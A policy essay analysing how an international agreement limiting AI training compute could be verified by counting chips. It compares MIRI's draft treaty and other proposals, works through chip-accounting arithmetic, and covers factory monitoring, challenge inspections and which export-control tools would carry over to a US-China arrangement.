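A government that objects to an American registry of its chips might accept one that also listed America's chips. Researchers have proposed several agreements in which states would limit the computation used to train any AI system and count chips to check compliance. No such agreement exists, and one would require a more complete inventory than export controls do. The United States now wants to know whether a particular chip has reached China, but under an agreement each country would want to know whether the other had declared all its chips, including those made domestically.

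### Why a limit on training needs a count of chips

The computation in a training run is

*C* = *N* × *s* × *u* × *t*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *s* is each chip's top speed, *u* is the share of that speed the run achieves, and *t* is how long it lasts. A state can hide what it is training, but if it has few chips outside the inspectors' view, it can't do much secret training in a reasonable time.

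MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². An H100 running at half its top speed on 8-bit numbers performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would need about a week to reach 10²² and two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft would therefore let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. The ban would have ruled out training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that took about three times the permitted computation.

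Chips are easier to count than the other ingredients of AI. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up very little space, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out. An inventory mainly helps inspectors show that no large cluster is missing from the declarations. They also have to check what the declared chips are doing.

### Inspecting a rival state

The United States sets its export controls unilaterally, and the inspected party is usually a company that wants to buy more chips. In an agreement with China, the inspected party would be a state, which could order its companies, customs officers and utilities to give inspectors the same false figures. Comparing independent records works well against smugglers, but the records are much less independent if one government controls everyone who keeps them.

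Verification would also have to be mutual, so Chinese inspectors would want to count chips in Virginia. This is because, as O'Gara and colleagues describe, if each side suspects the other of cheating, both have an incentive to race ahead, even if neither wants to.

The United States and China would start with different information. The United States could use Nvidia's sales records to learn how many American chips Chinese companies had bought legally, but not how many chips Huawei had made. China would know more about its own production, but would need American companies' records to estimate the American stock.

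Smuggled chips would need different treatment too. An H100 smuggled into Shenzhen is evidence of a crime under US export rules, but under an agreement China would have to declare it like any other chip. According to an estimate in the draft treaty, smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. China would be reluctant to list them if American prosecutors could use the list to find the suppliers, so the two governments might have to agree on an amnesty.

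### The accounting equation

For any period, the number of chips a country should have at the end is

*E* = *S* + *P* + *M* − *X* − *R*,

where *S* is the opening stock, *P* is domestic production, *M* is imports, *X* is exports, and *R* is the number of chips retired and destroyed. If the country declares a stock of *D*, the unexplained difference is *U* = *E* − *D*.

Suppose a country starts the year with 5 million chips, makes 1 million, imports 5 million, exports 500,000 and destroys 500,000. It should end the year with 10 million. If it declares 9.9 million, the error is only 1 percent, but 100,000 chips are unaccounted for.

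If they are H100s, they could form a very large cluster. At the draft treaty's assumed speed, the cluster would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours. It would reach 10²⁶, which Belfield describes as a standard threshold for extra regulatory scrutiny, in about 12 days. Even 1,000 missing H100s, an error of 0.01 percent, could reach the treaty's limit in 12 days. Enforcing this limit through chip accounting alone would therefore require extraordinarily accurate counts.

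The shortfall might be innocent, for example if a clerk had entered 12,500 eight-GPU servers twice. Serial numbers would help settle this, because inspectors could ask about particular chips. Inspectors could also check a random sample of the 9.9 million declared chips, but that would confirm only that those chips existed.

A more worrying problem is that the accounts can balance even when a country is hiding chips. Suppose the country made 1.1 million chips, reported 1 million, and put the other 100,000 in a secret building. The expected stock and the declared stock would both be 10 million, and inspectors could find every chip on the list. Understating the opening stock would have the same effect.

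Trade is easier to check, since one country's imports are another's exports. If every country with chips took part, trade would cancel out of the world total, which would then depend only on the opening stock, production and destruction.

### Four proposals compared

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed an early scheme that combined a chip count with checks on how the chips were used. Firmware would occasionally save a copy of a neural network's weights (the numbers it learns in training) from the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough records to prove how it had produced those weights, and an inspector could later check the saved copy against the records. Monitoring the supply chain would prevent anyone from building up a large stock of chips hidden from inspectors.

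Later proposals keep this combination but differ in their limits and penalties:

| Proposal | What it covers | Declarations | Checks on chip factories | Response to violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit, 2023 | Training on large numbers of specialized chips | Chip owners and training records | International monitoring of advanced factories | Last holder answers for missing chips |
| Belfield, 2024 | State-of-the-art AI chips | Chip transfers, large data centers and large cloud jobs | Producers' reports and random audits | No further exports of advanced chips |
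| *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025 | Thousands of chips used for several months | Ownership and use of large clusters | Random custody checks from manufacture to destruction | Left to states, with options from sanctions to attacks |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | Training above 10²² operations and clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Chip register, transfers and planned training runs | Monitoring from memory production to server assembly | Sanctions first, with military action as a last resort |

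Belfield's plan, the Secure Chips Agreement, most resembles export controls. A new international agency would check countries' AI safety rules, and members would refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that failed. Belfield expects China to remain outside the agency and acknowledges that importers such as Saudi Arabia might resent the arrangement. The plan gives excluded countries a reason to comply by offering them a way back in, but it would not produce a count of Chinese-made chips.

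*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification for agreements between rivals. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached from outside, which would either record data passing between chips or measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. The three that rely on people could start soonest, because they do not need complex new technology. They take advantage of how hard it is to keep a secret among many people, such as the 529 contributors Meta listed for its Llama 3 models. But there will be fewer potential informants as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

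### Monitoring the factories

According to the draft treaty, TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips used in AI, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged beside the processor. Inspectors would follow both components through testing and packaging until the finished chips reached declared data centers. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

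Counting finished chips as they leave the factory would leave a gap, because some dies on every wafer are defective and a plant could overstate how many. Suppose a plant processes 20,000 wafers a year with 60 dies on each, and 70 percent of the dies work. It makes 840,000 good dies. If it reports that only 60 percent work, it can write off 120,000 good dies as scrap.

Inspectors could prevent this by testing and destroying the supposed scrap. They could also compare the plant's reported output with the memory it receives. If each chip needs six stacks of memory, 840,000 chips need about 5 million stacks, while the reported 720,000 need 4.3 million. To hide the difference, the plant would also need an undeclared source of memory. But chipmakers treat their yields as trade secrets and would not want a rival country's inspectors to learn them.

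The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles is a partial precedent. It let American and Soviet inspectors monitor the exits of former missile factories for 13 years and weigh, and in some cases x-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Inspecting exits would achieve much less for AI chips, because a chip fits in a pocket and its function isn't obvious from the outside.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China does not recognize it as a state, which creates a diplomatic problem. The draft suggests copying the IAEA's agreement with Taiwan and the United States, which lets the agency inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities.

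Chinese production is a harder problem. The draft mentions China's emerging supply chain for AI chips but gives few details of how inspectors would monitor it. China would have to let inspectors into factories that it is building partly to escape American control. In return, it would gain influence over American factories, because any transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of an executive council initially made up of the United States and China. China could therefore block new machines for a plant in Arizona, which Congress would be unlikely to accept.

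### Chips hidden before the count

An account also needs an opening stock, which nobody knows today. Epoch AI could not trace 22 percent of the chips in its world total to a known company outside China. That share is far larger than the 1 percent error in the example, though the Chinese government could presumably account for many of these chips.

Under the draft, governments would look for the remaining chips using compulsory declarations, several years of sales records, interviews with data center technicians, and checks on repair shops. They could also buy chips from their owners or offer cheap electricity at monitored sites. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum, since the violator may be their own government.

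The draft's timetable for registering clusters is inconsistent. The treaty text gives states 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Under a table in the appendix, they would register clusters of 1,000 by day 10 and clusters of 100 by day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year. The slower schedule makes sense because its dates roughly match the time each cluster would need to perform 10²⁴ operations. Many honest governments would probably miss the 120-day deadline.

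Belfield is less worried about hidden stocks because new chips quickly make old ones obsolete. That is a good argument if companies need the latest chips to compete, but it is weaker under an agreement that stops the competition, because old chips would then keep their value for longer. According to the draft treaty, the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, regardless of how many others exist.

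### Access without spying

Sharing data center addresses is sensitive but has a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Checking how the chips are used could reveal much more, including model weights, customers' data and military work.

Neither side would have much reason to trust security features that the other had designed. China might suspect a hidden function in an Nvidia chip, and the United States might suspect one in a Huawei chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore suggests simple monitoring devices with published designs that both sides have examined. The host could take some of them apart and limit how much data the others sent.

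To analyze the data, the inspecting state could supply and operate computers in a room whose exits the host controlled. The inspectors could take out only a small result, such as "pass" or "fail". Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that states could circumvent the technical layers until there is substantial progress. Verification under the draft treaty would begin with inspectors permanently on site, and any chips whose use they could not verify would be switched off.

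The draft allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites. The host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and in the meantime officials could search vehicles leaving the site. But every member of the executive council would have to consent to each inspection, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the other side still wouldn't know what was in the building.

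Each country would also face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. If intelligence agencies suspected 200 buildings and only one contained a secret cluster, inspecting 20 at random would have a 10 percent chance of finding it.

### When the same chips can do more

The draft counts H100-equivalents because faster chips would undermine a limit on the number of chips alone. Better training methods are harder to handle. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, keeping the same control over capabilities would require lowering the limit of 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and 0.6 after three, when inspectors would have to look for single chips. Sudden advances could be worse. By one estimate, a single invention, the transformer design behind modern language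 models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

The draft would therefore ban research into more efficient general-purpose training and into better AI chips. A chip inventory can't verify such a ban, because a few researchers may be able to do the work on ordinary computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more cautious about what limits can achieve. It says that preventing violations indefinitely with a fixed amount of computation is probably impossible, and it would use verification to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread. That seems a more realistic purpose for a chip inventory, unless states also found a way to verify the research ban.

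The draft also lets people keep running existing AI models because, as of August 2025, these did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. That judgment is now more than a year old. If a model can do useful AI research, inspectors would have to monitor what people ask it to do as well as what they train, which the draft says would be much harder.

### Responding to a violation

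Under the draft treaty, a state accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If the council then ordered an inspection at once, the state could take another day to open the site. In those six days, 100,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, 50 times the treaty's limit. The parties would therefore have to find a large secret cluster before anyone used it.

If sanctions failed, the draft would permit sabotage, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Members would promise not to treat a justified strike as a provocation. That promise might hold if the target were a small country, but the United States and China seem unlikely to keep it after an attack on their own data centers.

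A state could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. A state that left in order to build more powerful AI would have a strong incentive to ignore this requirement. As an alternative, the draft mentions putting some of the chips in other countries, which could seize them if their owner withdrew.

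### Which export-control tools carry over

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that verification methods developed for export control could later help monitor AI agreements. This is more plausible for the technical methods than for the legal ones:

| Tool | Use in an agreement |
|---|---|
| Serial numbers and device keys | Useful if both sides trust whoever certifies the keys |
| Custody records and registries | Useful if a second state can check them |
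| Random inspections | Useful if the host grants access |
| Delay-based location verification | Can show that a chip has not left a region, but states are capable attackers |
| US license conditions and fines | Depend on US jurisdiction |
| Refusing the next shipment | Depends on the target needing imported chips |

Delay measurement would also have a different task under an agreement, which might require proof that a GPU in China was in a particular building. Inspectors would need a landmark server inside the building and assurance that the state had not copied the GPU's key. The draft treaty gives firmware-based tracking only a supporting role, partly because owners could refuse to install the firmware.

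Experience with export enforcement could still show how often clerks make mistakes, how many chips fail each year, and how long it takes to reconcile two companies' records. Negotiators need those figures to decide how large an unexplained difference should trigger an inspection. They would be weaker evidence of how well a method resists a determined state, since most smugglers have far fewer resources than a state.

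The power to withhold chips is strongest while China depends on foreign chips and equipment. Belfield acknowledges that export controls encourage countries to build their own supply chains, though in 2024 he thought China was years or even decades from self-sufficiency. If China becomes self-sufficient, the United States will have less to offer in exchange for access to Chinese factories, and inspectors will have more factories to monitor.
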